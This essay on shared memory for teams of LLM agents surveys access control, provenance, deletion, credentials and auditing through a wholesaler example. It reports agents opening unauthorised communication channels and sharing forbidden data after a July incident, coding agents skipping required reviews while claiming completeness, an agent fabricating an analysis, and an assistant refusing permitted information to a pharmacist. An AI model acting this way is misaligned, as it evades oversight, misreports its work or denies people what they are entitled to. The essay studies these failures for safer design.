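According to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), current frameworks either share all memory, which leaks private information, or give each agent its own store, which stops agents from learning from one another. In *Collaborative Memory*, Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025) propose combining a private store for each user with a shared one. Administrators decide which agents each user may use and which resources, such as databases, each agent may use. They can change these permissions at any time. Every memory entry carries a fixed record of when it was made, for which user, by which agents and from which resources.

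When an agent works for a user, it may read an entry only if two conditions hold at that moment:

- the user may use every agent that contributed to the entry;
- the agent may use every resource that went into the entry.

Suppose the wholesaler's credit agent consults the bank records and writes the entry "Balance $12,000, invoice unpaid". The sales agent can't read the entry because it has no access to bank records. If the IT manager gave the sales agent access on Monday and withdrew it on Friday, the agent could read the entry only between those days, although it might keep a copy.

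The rule depends only on how an entry was made, not on what it contains, so it can be too strict or too lax. The shipping agent couldn't read even "Approved up to $50,000", with every private detail removed, because that entry also comes from the bank records. But if a customer mentioned a secret merger to the sales agent and the remark reached the shared store, anyone allowed to use that agent might see it. A language model can redact entries before they are stored, but Rezazadeh and colleagues concede that models sometimes break the policies they are given.

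In their first test, five simulated users asked questions about news articles. When half the questions overlapped, sharing memory reduced calls to the databases by 61 per cent compared with separate memories, and average accuracy stayed above 90 per cent. But every user in that test could see everything. In a second test, four job roles had different permissions. Calls also fell, but the answers could not be checked because the questions had no set correct answers. In a third, the researchers granted and withdrew permissions during the test, and agents used only the resources open to them at the time. These small simulations show that the design can work, but not how well it would work in a large company.

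### When the limits fail

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* distinguishes four ways a shared memory can fail, all of which could happen at the wholesaler.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised leakage | The sales agent finds notes meant only for the credit department |
| Stale propagation | The credit manager lowers a limit, but the shipping agent still reads the old one |
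| Contradiction persistence | "Cleared" and "not cleared" both stay in the store |
| Provenance collapse | Nobody can tell who wrote "Customer cleared" |

In the proposed architecture, an entry's scope may be one agent, a team, the whole organisation or a specially restricted group. A search first collects entries whose meaning is close to the query. It then removes those the agent may not see, deals with outdated ones, attaches each entry's origin and ranks the rest. Many memory products rely on closeness of meaning alone, so they may return a secret that closely matches the query.

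Margalit and colleagues tested these ideas on their MemClaw service at the end of May 2026. They set up four teams of six agents and planted eight secrets. Agents with no right to a secret ran 164 searches, and the secret turned up in 72 of them, or 44 per cent. In another test, agents outside a team ran 80 searches and found none of its 40 shared facts. A test that finds no leaks is therefore weak evidence that the limits hold elsewhere, even within the same product.

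The tests also found a fault in how agents fetched entries. An agent that knew an entry's ID could request it directly, without searching. The service correctly identified the agent but checked only whether the entry belonged to the same client organisation. The company fixed this the next day. In a repeat test, agents without the necessary permission failed in all 36 attempts to fetch other teams' entries, and agents with permission succeeded in all 36.

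The last fault affected corrections. MemClaw has a filter that rejects near-duplicates, and a separate process that then lets a new fact replace an old one. A correction can be worded almost identically to the entry it contradicts, so the filter can reject it before it replaces anything. In testing, the filter rejected 206 of 400 entries, partly because the test sentences were so alike. When both versions of a fact got into the store, the newer one replaced the older in all 90 cases. At the wholesaler, the filter might reject "Customer not cleared" as a repeat of "Customer cleared", leaving the false entry in place.

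The tests did not compare MemClaw with other products, but the faults they found are probably not unusual. The database company Neo4j warns in its documentation, *Cross-agent memory sharing*, that attaching a user's name to an entry does not make every search filter by that name. One of its search functions accepts a session number but doesn't filter by it. *AIM* (2026) describes a service that enforces privacy in the search index itself, which should help if its language model has correctly sorted the entries into private and shared. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) warns against relying on low leakage in tests. A real shared memory would still need access control, a privacy review, users' consent, and a way for users to inspect and delete what agents have learned from them.

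### Deciding what enters the common store

A company can also keep an entry out of the shared store until a person or a program has approved it. In *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026) argue that every shared memory has a rule for selecting entries, even if the rule is to accept everything. They describe four kinds of rule, which the table applies to the summariser's false entry.

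| Rule of selection | What happens to "Customer cleared" | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ungoverned persistence | The store accepts it | Plausible errors survive |
| Automatic selection | A program rejects it unless the bank records show a payment | Works only for things a program can measure |
| Constitutional or hybrid selection | A model rejects it because a written principle says a promise is not a payment | The principles may have gaps |
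| Human-ratified selection | The credit manager checks it before other agents can rely on it | Slow, and the reviewer may be biased or lack the knowledge |

Cuadros and colleagues don't rank these, since each suits different material. A bank payment is easy to check automatically, while a lesson about treating a difficult customer may need a person's judgement.

They also separate four layers of memory. The sales forecast would stay in the sales agent's own memory. A rule such as "never ship on a promise" would belong in the shared institutional memory, which has the strictest rules for what can be added. Old invoices would go into an archive, where agents could look them up without treating them as current instructions. The note "waiting for the bank to confirm payment" would go into the temporary memory for that order. Keeping some memory private also stops agents with different jobs from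 becoming alike.

An admission rule helps accountability by leaving a record of who drafted an entry, what evidence supported it, who approved it and which entry it replaced. The store also keeps rejected candidates and replaced versions. If the credit manager had approved "Customer cleared", the wholesaler would know whom to ask about it. But the credit manager would need enough time to check each entry, as the warehouse manager would to check each release of goods.

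The evidence comes from one running system, whose records in April 2026 contained 12 events and 8 principles. Before the system had admission rules, a memory file held three plausible but false entries until an audit found them. After the rules were added, an agent still invented an analysis of a source it had not read. The operator recorded the failure and approved a new principle that agents should abstain rather than make things up. There was no comparison system, so nobody can say whether the rules reduced errors.

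*Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes a workspace where colleagues share task settings, generated code and version details, but not conversations, reasoning or logs of tool use, which the workspace never stores. This protects whoever had the conversation, but an investigator would need much of the excluded material to establish why an agent acted, so the company would have to keep those records somewhere else.

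### Proving one fact without revealing the rest

The credit agent could prove that a customer has approval up to $50,000 without revealing the customer's accounts. It would need a credential, which is a digitally signed set of facts.

First, the credit department's computer prepares the facts. For each one it generates a long random number, called a salt, and calculates a digest:

digest = H(salt, name of the fact, value)

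H is a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a short code called a digest. The same input always gives the same digest, but nobody can feasibly recover the input from its digest or find another input with the same digest. The department signs the list of digests and gives it to the credit agent, along with the salts and values. The agent then sends the stock system the signed list, with the salts and values for only the items it is revealing.

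| Fact | Value | Digest on the signed list | What the stock system receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Number 4417 | d1 | d1, the salt and the value |
| Approval | Up to $50,000 | d2 | d2, the salt and the value |
| Bank account | The account number | d3 | d3 only |
| Balance | $12,000 | d4 | d4 only |

The stock system checks the department's signature, recalculates d1 and d2 from the salts and values, and confirms that both are on the list. This shows that customer 4417 has approval for the $40,000 order, while d3 and d4 reveal nothing useful.

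Without salts, the hidden facts would be easy to guess. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, so a computer could quickly hash them all and look for d3. A random 128-bit salt makes this search infeasible. SD-JWT, a standard for credentials, uses salted hashes this way.

An agent that can choose what to reveal could mislead readers by leaving something out. The credit manager had approved new orders on the condition that the overdue invoice cleared first. If that condition were a separate fact in the credential, the agent could show the approval without it, and a genuine signature would then support a false clearance. The department should put the approval and its condition in one fact, or leave the condition and the expiry date unhashed so that every reader sees them. It should also tie the credential to the credit agent's own key, so that another agent can't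 use a copy.

The signature shows that the department approved the customer, but the stock system can't judge whether the approval was right without seeing the accounts. If an auditor later obtains the salt and value behind the hidden digest d4, she can confirm that the department based its decision on a balance of $12,000. The department can't substitute a more favorable figure, because it wouldn't match the signed digest.

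### Can an agent be useful, discreet and forgetful?

People usually question a shared assistant in ordinary language, and the assistant has to work out what each of them is allowed to know. *GATEMEM* (Ren et al., 2026) measures how well assistants do this. Each of its 91 episodes has about 223 messages and events and about 13 people. At 2,218 checkpoints across all episodes, somebody asks the assistant a question. The assistant knows who is asking and what the rules are, but not what the question is meant to test.

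The benchmark scores three things:

- **Utility (U)** is the share of permitted questions that the agent answers completely and with current information.
- **Access violations (A)** are the share of forbidden questions on which it leaks protected information or fails to refuse or redact.
- **Forgetting failures (F)** are the share of questions about deleted information on which it reveals or confirms the information, or fails to reply that it has no such memory.

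The overall score is U × (1 − A) × (1 − F), so an agent gets zero if it refuses every question or leaks every secret. The table shows results as percentages for GPT-5.4, one of six models tested.

| Memory system | Medical: U | Medical: A | Medical: F | Medical: overall | Office: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the prompt | 91.4 | 10.4 | 2.3 | 80.1 | 56.5 |
| Search of past messages | 64.8 | 25.0 | 7.9 | 44.7 | 47.0 |
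| Search with access rules | 37.1 | 10.9 | 4.0 | 31.8 | 57.0 |
| A-MEM | 65.7 | 24.0 | 6.8 | 46.6 | 48.3 |
| Mem0 | 38.1 | 28.1 | 5.6 | 25.8 | 28.8 |
| ReMeM-I | 56.7 | 28.6 | 9.0 | 36.8 | 40.0 |
| ReMeM-S | 54.1 | 26.3 | 8.7 | 36.4 | 38.4 |

The last four are dedicated memory systems, and none of them beat the simple method of giving the model everything. That method usually came first with the other models too, although it used the most text. This is a problem for selective disclosure, because the most useful agent had also seen every secret. That agent still failed 34 per cent of the access tests in the office setting. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the agent given everything answered 88 per cent of permitted office questions but failed 69 per cent of the access tests and 65 per cent of the forgetting tests, for an overall score of 9.6.

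Adding access rules to the search reduced medical access violations from 25.0 to 10.9 per cent, but utility fell from 64.8 to 37.1 per cent. The rules sometimes removed evidence the agent needed and sometimes made it too cautious. One agent refused to tell a pharmacist what was on a patient's current medication card, although the pharmacist was entitled to know.

Other failures were subtler than a plain leak. When a relative asked whether a patient's chart concerned dermatology or a sexually transmitted infection, two systems labelled their replies as redacted but still named a type of chart. In another case, someone asked whether a deleted instruction had said to ask for a particular manager after 6 pm, and an agent would restore the deleted fact by answering yes.

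Ren and colleagues wrote the episodes with a language model's help and used GPT-4o to mark the answers, though human markers agreed with it at least 97.7 per cent of the time. Newer models may do better. The benchmark also tests whether a model can keep a secret it has already read. When the store enforces an access rule, it doesn't rely on the model to withhold an entry, because the model never receives it.

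### Deleting what another entry has absorbed

A good forgetting score means only that the agent didn't reveal the information, which may still be in the store. In many memory systems, "forgetting" means that old entries gradually rank lower in searches, and Ding and colleagues point out that the right query can still find them. Even when a user deletes an entry, the system usually keeps any summaries and search indexes derived from it.

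In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) measured how much information survives deletion. They stored an invented secret code in an agent's memory, had the system summarise the memory, and deleted the original message. When they asked for the code directly, the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave it in 68 per cent of 200 cases, and in 64 per cent of another 200 cases that used less familiar kinds of data. Agents that had never received the code never produced it.

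This is hardly surprising, since the summaries copied the messages word for word. In a harder test, the memory held only the code's three parts, in separate entries, and the rule for combining them was public. Three models reconstructed the code in 62 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the data. When one part was missing, they never gave the full code, but they often revealed the other two parts.

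The researchers then deleted every summary based on the original message and rebuilt the summaries from the remaining messages. After that, no model recovered the code. But the test had a complete record of which messages went into each summary, and some copies would survive if that record had gaps. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) proposes DeLLM, a program that keeps such a record for conversations with a language model. It treats a deletion as correct only if everything the model derived from the message is also deleted, with some loss of usefulness.

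Privacy and accountability need some of the same records. If a shared memory records where each summary came from, an investigator can trace how "a promise to pay" became "Customer cleared", and the same records can be used to find which summaries to delete when the customer withdraws the information. Without that provenance, neither task can be done reliably.

Even complete links inside the store don't cover copies outside it. Another firm's agent may hold one, or an agent may still have the fact in its context and write it back later. Saleh and colleagues tested a filter to stop deleted facts from being written back. The system keeps a digest of each deleted fact, made with a secret key, and rejects any new entry that matches. The filter blocks exact copies without storing the fact itself, but a reworded version would get through, and copies already in the store are unaffected.

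### Who may open the record?

Audits often need information that would have to be deleted under privacy rules. Cuadros and colleagues want a memory store to mark false entries as replaced and never erase them, so that the correction is visible. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar system, Kumiho, which keeps every old version for auditors but leaves old versions out of ordinary searches. A customer who had asked the wholesaler to erase her bank details would reasonably object to finding them in an old version.

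Secrecy can also hide who is responsible. If the shipping agent can see only "approved", neither it nor the warehouse manager can detect that the condition is missing. A manager could mark an embarrassing entry as private, or delete it as personal data shortly before an audit. Evidence can also disappear without bad intent, as it did when OpenAI rebuilt its package store in early July and erased the agents' earlier messages. So someone must be able to open the hidden part of the record, and the company should decide in advance who may do so and when.

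A Chinese scheme for identifying agents shows how this might work and where it can go wrong. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) call it split-knowledge binding in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*. They work for organisations that built or run the scheme, and their paper has no results from real use because they published it before the scheme's planned launch in the third quarter of 2026.

A person who wants to register an agent first proves who they are to an identity service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The service sends a reference number to a second agency, the State Information Center, without revealing the person's name. The Center links that number to the agent and issues a credential confirming that the agent has a verified owner. Neither agency alone can connect the agent to its owner.

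| Party | What it knows |
|---|---|
| A business the agent deals with | The agent's address, and that a verified person stands behind it |
| State Information Center | Which agent goes with which reference number |
| Ministry of Public Security | Which person goes with which reference number |
| A legal authority, after two separate demands | Which person owns the agent |

If an agent commits fraud, the business keeps the credential that the agent presented. A legal authority first requires the Center to hand over the reference number, then the ministry to match it to a name. Someone who broke into one agency's database would get only half the link between the credential and the owner's name. The victim has to rely on the authorities to trace the owner.

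He and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses. Both agencies belong to one state, and only law and policy prevent it from combining their records improperly. The owner receives no notice of a trace made in legal proceedings. He and colleagues concede that using cryptography to require several parties to cooperate in each trace would resist abuse better, but this would mean redesigning the national identity service.

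The scheme has gaps in accountability too. Sub-agents that share their parent's connection to the system also share its key, so a trace leads to the whole cluster and can't show which of them acted. Somebody could also pay a stranger to register an agent, and then even a correct trace would identify the stranger rather than the person who paid.

Splitting a trace between two agencies protects owners but also makes the investigators harder to check. Each agency can log its own part, but no one can combine the two logs to review the whole trace, because whoever did so could identify the owner. He and colleagues suggest an oversight body with the power to compare the logs under its own legal safeguards. Without such a body, each agency might mistake a series of improper traces for ordinary business.

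The wholesaler could manage with a simpler arrangement. It could keep the full log in a sealed store that no agent can read, and require both an auditor and a manager from an uninvolved department to open it. They would have to state a reason, such as a loss or a customer's complaint, and could open only the entries linked to that incident. The system would record each opening in a log that neither could alter, and the company would normally tell the customers concerned. If two firms shared the memory, neither should be able to block an opening alone, since the firm with more to hide would have a stronger reason to refuse.

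Sealed records also need an end date. The wholesaler might keep the contents until the period for legal claims ends, or longer if a dispute has begun, then destroy the values and salts but keep the signed digests. The log would still show who wrote an entry, who read it and when. But nobody could recover the customer's balance, and an auditor could no longer check whether the credit department was right to approve the order.

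## How much collaboration is lost when every action must be traceable?

Signed entries, permission checks and sealed logs take time and computing power. How much collaboration a company loses depends on which of these it uses. Recording who wrote an entry doesn't stop anyone from reading it. Checking an entry before an agent acts on it causes a delay, and limiting who can read it may leave an agent without a fact it needs.

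### Five ways to connect agents

The table compares five designs as companies might typically run them. A complete log outside the agents' reach would help an auditor in any of the five.

| Design | What agents can learn from one another | What an auditor can reconstruct | Where one error spreads | Tokens, delay and storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated agents | Nothing until someone combines their results | Each agent's work, separately | Into the combined result, if nobody compares the answers | Agents repeat one another's work but never wait; one log each |
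| Orchestrator with sub-agents | What the orchestrator passes on | Who assigned each task and what came back | From the orchestrator to every sub-agent; the orchestrator may catch a sub-agent's error | Extra tokens for instructions and reports; delay while the orchestrator waits |
| Direct messages | What other agents choose to send | The whole exchange, after combining many logs | To every agent that receives the message or hears it repeated | Messages multiply as the team grows; many copies to store |
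| Common store with provenance and scopes | Whatever their permissions allow | Who wrote, read and changed each entry | To permitted readers, whom the auditor can identify | A few tokens per label; a check on each read; old versions to keep |
| Undifferentiated pool | Everything in the pool | What the pool contains now | To any reader, with no trail to follow | The least to run and store, but an investigation may be expensive |

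### When does working together help?

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, and gave every design the same tools, instructions and total budget for reasoning. In "independent" teams, agents worked alone and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In "centralised" teams, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked the results. In "decentralised" teams, agents debated one another directly.

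The table gives results for five of the six sets. The last three columns show how much better or worse each team did than the single agent.

| Tasks | Single agent's success | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
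| Repairing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, because one can read the news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. The Minecraft tasks don't divide this way. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent did anything necessary.

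The average change across all six sets and all kinds of team was close to zero. The best-supported result was that extra agents tended not to help once a single agent succeeded about 45 per cent of the time. Newer models will probably pass that mark on more of these tasks, so a team would have less to add.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports a larger gain. An orchestrator with sub-agents did 90.2 per cent better than a single agent on the company's own research test. For example, the team could list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, while the single agent searched slowly and failed. However, the teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four times as many. On a separate test of web searching, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance.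 Part of the gain may therefore have come from using more tokens, and a test that gives both systems the same number of tokens, like that of Kim and colleagues, would not show that part.

*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) isolates the effect of a common store, which neither of the earlier comparisons does. Each agent needed a value that its partner held. In one condition the two agents used the same store, and in the other each had a private store that worked the same way. Joint success occurred only with the shared store. With private stores, the agents used extra operations looking for a value that could never arrive.

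Sharing also depended on one sentence in the instructions, which told agents to check the store again before submitting. Agents running on GPT-6 Astra looked in the store at the start, when it was still empty. With that sentence, both agents succeeded in 49 of 50 runs in one version of the experiment and 47 in the other. Without it, both succeeded in one run of the first version and none of the second. Before blaming access controls for poor teamwork, a company should check whether its agents are reading what they already have permission to read.

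### How far does one error spread?

Kim and colleagues also estimated how much extra work errors caused as they passed through a team. Relative to a single agent, set at 1, the figure was 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised teams and 4.4 for centralised teams. In a centralised team, an orchestrator can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer, and in a decentralised team, agents can challenge one another in debate, but nobody checked the independent agents' answers.

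Independent teams failed on 63 per cent of tasks, compared with 53 per cent for single agents, 54 per cent for centralised teams and 52 per cent for decentralised ones, so they did not fail 17 times as often. The measure also didn't predict a team's success once the researchers accounted for other factors. The independent teams would probably have done better if the program had compared their answers, so the results don't show that isolation itself spreads errors.

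The extra checking took more turns. A single agent needed about 7 turns per task, an independent team 11, a decentralised team 26 and a centralised team 28. A hybrid design, in which agents reported to an orchestrator and also talked to one another, needed 44 turns and did no better overall. Misunderstandings and conflicts between agents were also far more common in the hybrid design.

An orchestrator makes auditing easier too, because instructions and results pass through one place. A company that already uses one may give up little by recording them. But if the orchestrator misreads the task, every sub-agent may work from the same mistake.

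### Why agents may need to share everything

Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, gives an example in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025) of two agents building a copy of the game *Flappy Bird*. One misunderstands its assignment and makes a background that looks like *Super Mario Bros*. The other makes a bird that doesn't move as it should. A third agent then has to combine the mismatched parts.

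Giving both agents the original instructions is not enough, because each makes small decisions that nobody wrote down, such as which visual style to use. Yan therefore recommended sharing agents' full histories, not only individual messages. The simplest way to do this is to have one agent do the whole job in sequence, which is also one of the easiest arrangements to audit.

This is a strong argument against strict limits on reading, because a manager can't foresee every small decision and so can't know in advance everything each agent will need to read. It is weaker against provenance, since labeling a history with its author's name doesn't make it harder for another agent to read in full.

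Sharing more context can also do harm. *CoMemBench* (Zhao, Kong and colleagues, 2026) has 800 jobs of about ten linked tasks each, plus a second version of every job with one misleading record added, such as an outdated result or one from another branch of the work. Broader context gave agents more of the information they needed, but could also make it easier for the misleading record to affect their work.

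A company can let its agents share selectively without deciding every case in advance. *Learning to Share* (Fioresi, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) describes several teams of agents working on the same question in parallel, with a small model trained to choose which steps to put in a common memory. Each team saw short summaries of the stored steps and could open the full output of any that looked useful. The teams finished sooner than teams without a shared memory, with answers that were at least as good. Sharing indiscriminately did not bring similar gains.

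Training gave the small model extra credit for storing steps that a team later opened, provided the task went well. This required a record of what the agents had read, which is also one of the records an auditor needs most. The stored entries held only a summary and an output, with no field for the author. Adding one would probably have added little overhead.

### Why a checker should not read the notes

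Ten months after his first essay, Yan (2026) described in *Multi-Agents* a case where sharing less works better. Cognition has one agent review the code that another has written. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes, about 58 per cent of them severe. Yan reports that review works best when the two agents share no context beforehand, though he gives no figures for that comparison. A reviewer that sees only the code may question a bad instruction that the coder accepted, and it has less text to keep track of. The coder, which has the user's request, then decides which findings matter.

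*VADE* (2026) reports figures for a similar comparison. In its normal procedure, a second worker derives an answer from the evidence without seeing the existing analysis. The researchers replaced this worker with an inspector that saw both. The inspector caught most numerical errors and missing evidence, but it missed 16 of 28 cases in which the analysis was consistent and the evidence also supported a different reasonable answer. An inspector at the wholesaler who read "Customer cleared" first might likewise look for evidence that fits it.

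Checkers can make the same mistake without reading each other's notes. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two programs that used different programming languages and data structures to check figures about satellites. The programs agreed on seven published counts. Three of the counts were wrong, one by more than a factor of four, because both programs relied on the same misreading of the catalogue's status codes.

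Two agents that run on the same model may have the same weaknesses. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), one such agent failed 39.4 per cent of its missions and the other 37.2 per cent. If their failures had been unrelated, both would have failed on about 15 per cent of missions (0.394 × 0.372), but both failed on 36.3 per cent. In one arrangement tested, one agent handed its work to the other, which could explain some of the overlap there. Agents from different vendors also tended to fail together, though less strongly.

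*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a group is worth when its members' errors are correlated:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × γ)

Here n is the number of voters and γ is the correlation between their errors. If γ is 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones. The failure rates in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* imply a correlation of about 0.92, so the two agents were equivalent to about 1.04 independent agents. If every further copy were as closely correlated, no number of copies would be equivalent to more than 1.1 independent agents.

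Unanimous agreement can be a warning sign. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) mathematically models workers who are normally wrong 20 per cent of the time. In one case out of ten, a shared problem raises this to 90 per cent. The majority is wrong in 11.75 per cent of all votes, but in 24.28 per cent of unanimous ones. These figures match a panel of nine workers. All nine are right only 13 per cent of the time in normal conditions (0.8⁹), but all nine are wrong 39 per cent of the time under the shared problem (0.9⁹). Cases with the shared problem therefore make up a larger proportion of unanimous votes than of all votes. The effect disappears when the shared problem is milder, so agreement is only suspicious when the workers may have a strong common source of error.

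If ten entries record that the customer has paid, provenance lets a reader see whether they come from ten sources or repeat one. Without it, both cases look the same. A record of reads can also show whether a reviewer saw the original notes before reaching its own conclusion, and whether it did the review at all. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68 per cent of runs. In 80 per cent of those runs, the agents claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap.

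The arguments for sharing memory and for keeping it separate mostly concern different jobs. Agents that build something together need to know one another's decisions, while an agent that checks the result should form its own view before reading the notes. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a middle option for grading an agent's work, in which one search gathers evidence for several related criteria but the verifier assesses each criterion separately.

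It is still unclear how separate a checker must be from the agent whose work it checks. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) asks whether a checker needs only a separate context or a different model as well. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) adds that checks can differ in the standard they apply and in who is responsible for them, but leaves open which differences reduce shared failures.

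### Official and improvised channels

After the July attack, OpenAI wrote in its incident report that communication between agents is not inherently problematic, but can create risk. The company trains its main models to communicate through a collaboration tool, which lets a model start a small number of sub-agents, divide work among them and exchange information with them. OpenAI contrasts this tool with the agents' improvised message board.

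OpenAI thinks the official tool indirectly encouraged the improvised channels. Agents had learned that collaboration helps, so some looked for other ways to collaborate when the tool was off. In training, an agent would leave a note in shared infrastructure, often as a reminder to itself or to test the system. Another agent would find the note, infer that others were present and start using the same place to communicate. In one training run that OpenAI reviewed, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply.

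OpenAI sells agents that work together, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the comparisons by Kim and colleagues and by Anthropic support it for tasks that divide well. An official channel also gives a company an obvious place to record who sent what. Agents can still pass on a false or unlabelled claim through an approved tool, so the channel doesn't guarantee accountability. And if it is slow or restrictive, agents trained to collaborate may have more reason to improvise another one.

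### What does the tracing itself cost?

None of these comparisons tested the same shared memory with and without provenance, so they can't show directly how much collaboration is lost to traceability. Direct measurements appear to be scarce. The available evidence suggests that recording provenance adds little overhead, and that restricting access, checking entries and reading the records add more.

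Storage is unlikely to be a serious obstacle. If each of the 70,000 messages and files on the July board had carried 500 bytes of labels, the labels would have taken up 35 megabytes. At about four bytes per token, 1,300 transcripts of two million tokens each would take up about 10 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Reading the transcripts is much harder, and the outside investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents.

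Labels also take up tokens whenever an agent reads them, but an entry can link to its history instead of containing it. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) supports a standard that links each code change to the conversation that produced it. The links help keep personal information out of the main record. Cognition predicts that the links will also make agents more capable, because an agent can look up why someone wrote a piece of code, but it has not published a test of this.

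Good records can have other benefits that make up for the effort of keeping them. Anthropic could not tell why its research agents sometimes missed obvious information until it traced every step they took in live use. It monitors patterns in the agents' decisions without reading individual conversations. It also recommends that sub-agents save some of their work as files and give the orchestrator a reference to it. This avoids distortion from repeated retelling, saves the tokens needed to copy long results, and preserves the original results for auditors.

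Restrictions limit collaboration more. In earlier tests, access rules made GATEMEM's medical assistants much less useful, and Cerruti and colleagues' provenance filter blocked many legitimate requests along with the false permissions. Both used fairly crude rules, so more precise ones might limit collaboration less.

### Which losses can better tools remove?

A company can recover much of the collaboration it loses to poor tools. An agent that checks the shared memory only once needs a better instruction, and one that receives a distorted summary needs a link to the original. Anthropic's orchestrator had to wait for each group of sub-agents to finish, so one slow search could hold up the whole system. Anthropic expects to remove this delay eventually by letting agents work at different speeds, although that makes it harder to keep their results consistent.

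Other losses would remain even with better tools. If the wholesaler hides bank balances from its sales agent, the agent can't notice unexpected patterns in them. Better tools can show the agent that an order is approved, but they can't let it explore data it isn't allowed to see. A reviewer can't read the coder's notes first and still be independent of them. Waiting for a person's approval also takes time.

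Accidental collaboration is harder to classify. In Barcelona, agents benefited from one another's plans although nobody had arranged it. A company that allowed only planned exchanges would have prevented this, but the agents could probably have worked together just as well if it had labeled each plan with its author and purpose.

### When is a check worth the delay?

A company should record nearly everything, because nobody knows in advance which entry will matter. An agent may later base a shipment decision on a note written for a forecast, so the company should wait until an agent is about to use an entry before deciding how strictly to check it.

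As a rough guide, a check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

where p is the probability that the entry is wrong, d is the probability that the check would catch the error, L is the loss that the company could not reverse, and c is the cost of the check, including any delay. Suppose 2 per cent of clearances are false and a query to the bank would catch 80 per cent of these. Before a $40,000 shipment, the query is worth up to $640. If the same error would only make a forecast slightly wrong, at a cost of $50, the query is worth 80 cents.

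Being able to reverse an action reduces L. If the wholesaler could recall the lorry an hour later, it could let the agent act first and check afterwards. The formula is less helpful for rare disasters, where nobody knows p and the loss may fall on an outsider. The company may then underestimate both p and L, so a regulator or insurer may need to require a check.

Some systems already vary their checks in this way. OpenAI recommends a mode for its coding agent in which a second model reviews an action only if it needs elevated permissions, then blocks it or asks the user. The company says that in preliminary tests this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined from the July attack. Ordinary actions go ahead without a review, so collaboration on routine work loses almost nothing. However, this mode can miss a series of harmless-looking actions that are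 dangerous together if none of them needs elevated permissions.

Delay can also do irreversible harm. A patient may die because a hospital agent waited for a signature before ordering an emergency drug, though the wrong drug could also be fatal. The hospital could settle permissions for such emergencies in advance, so that the agent needs only a quick automatic check of the patient's allergies and a doctor reviews the full record immediately afterwards.
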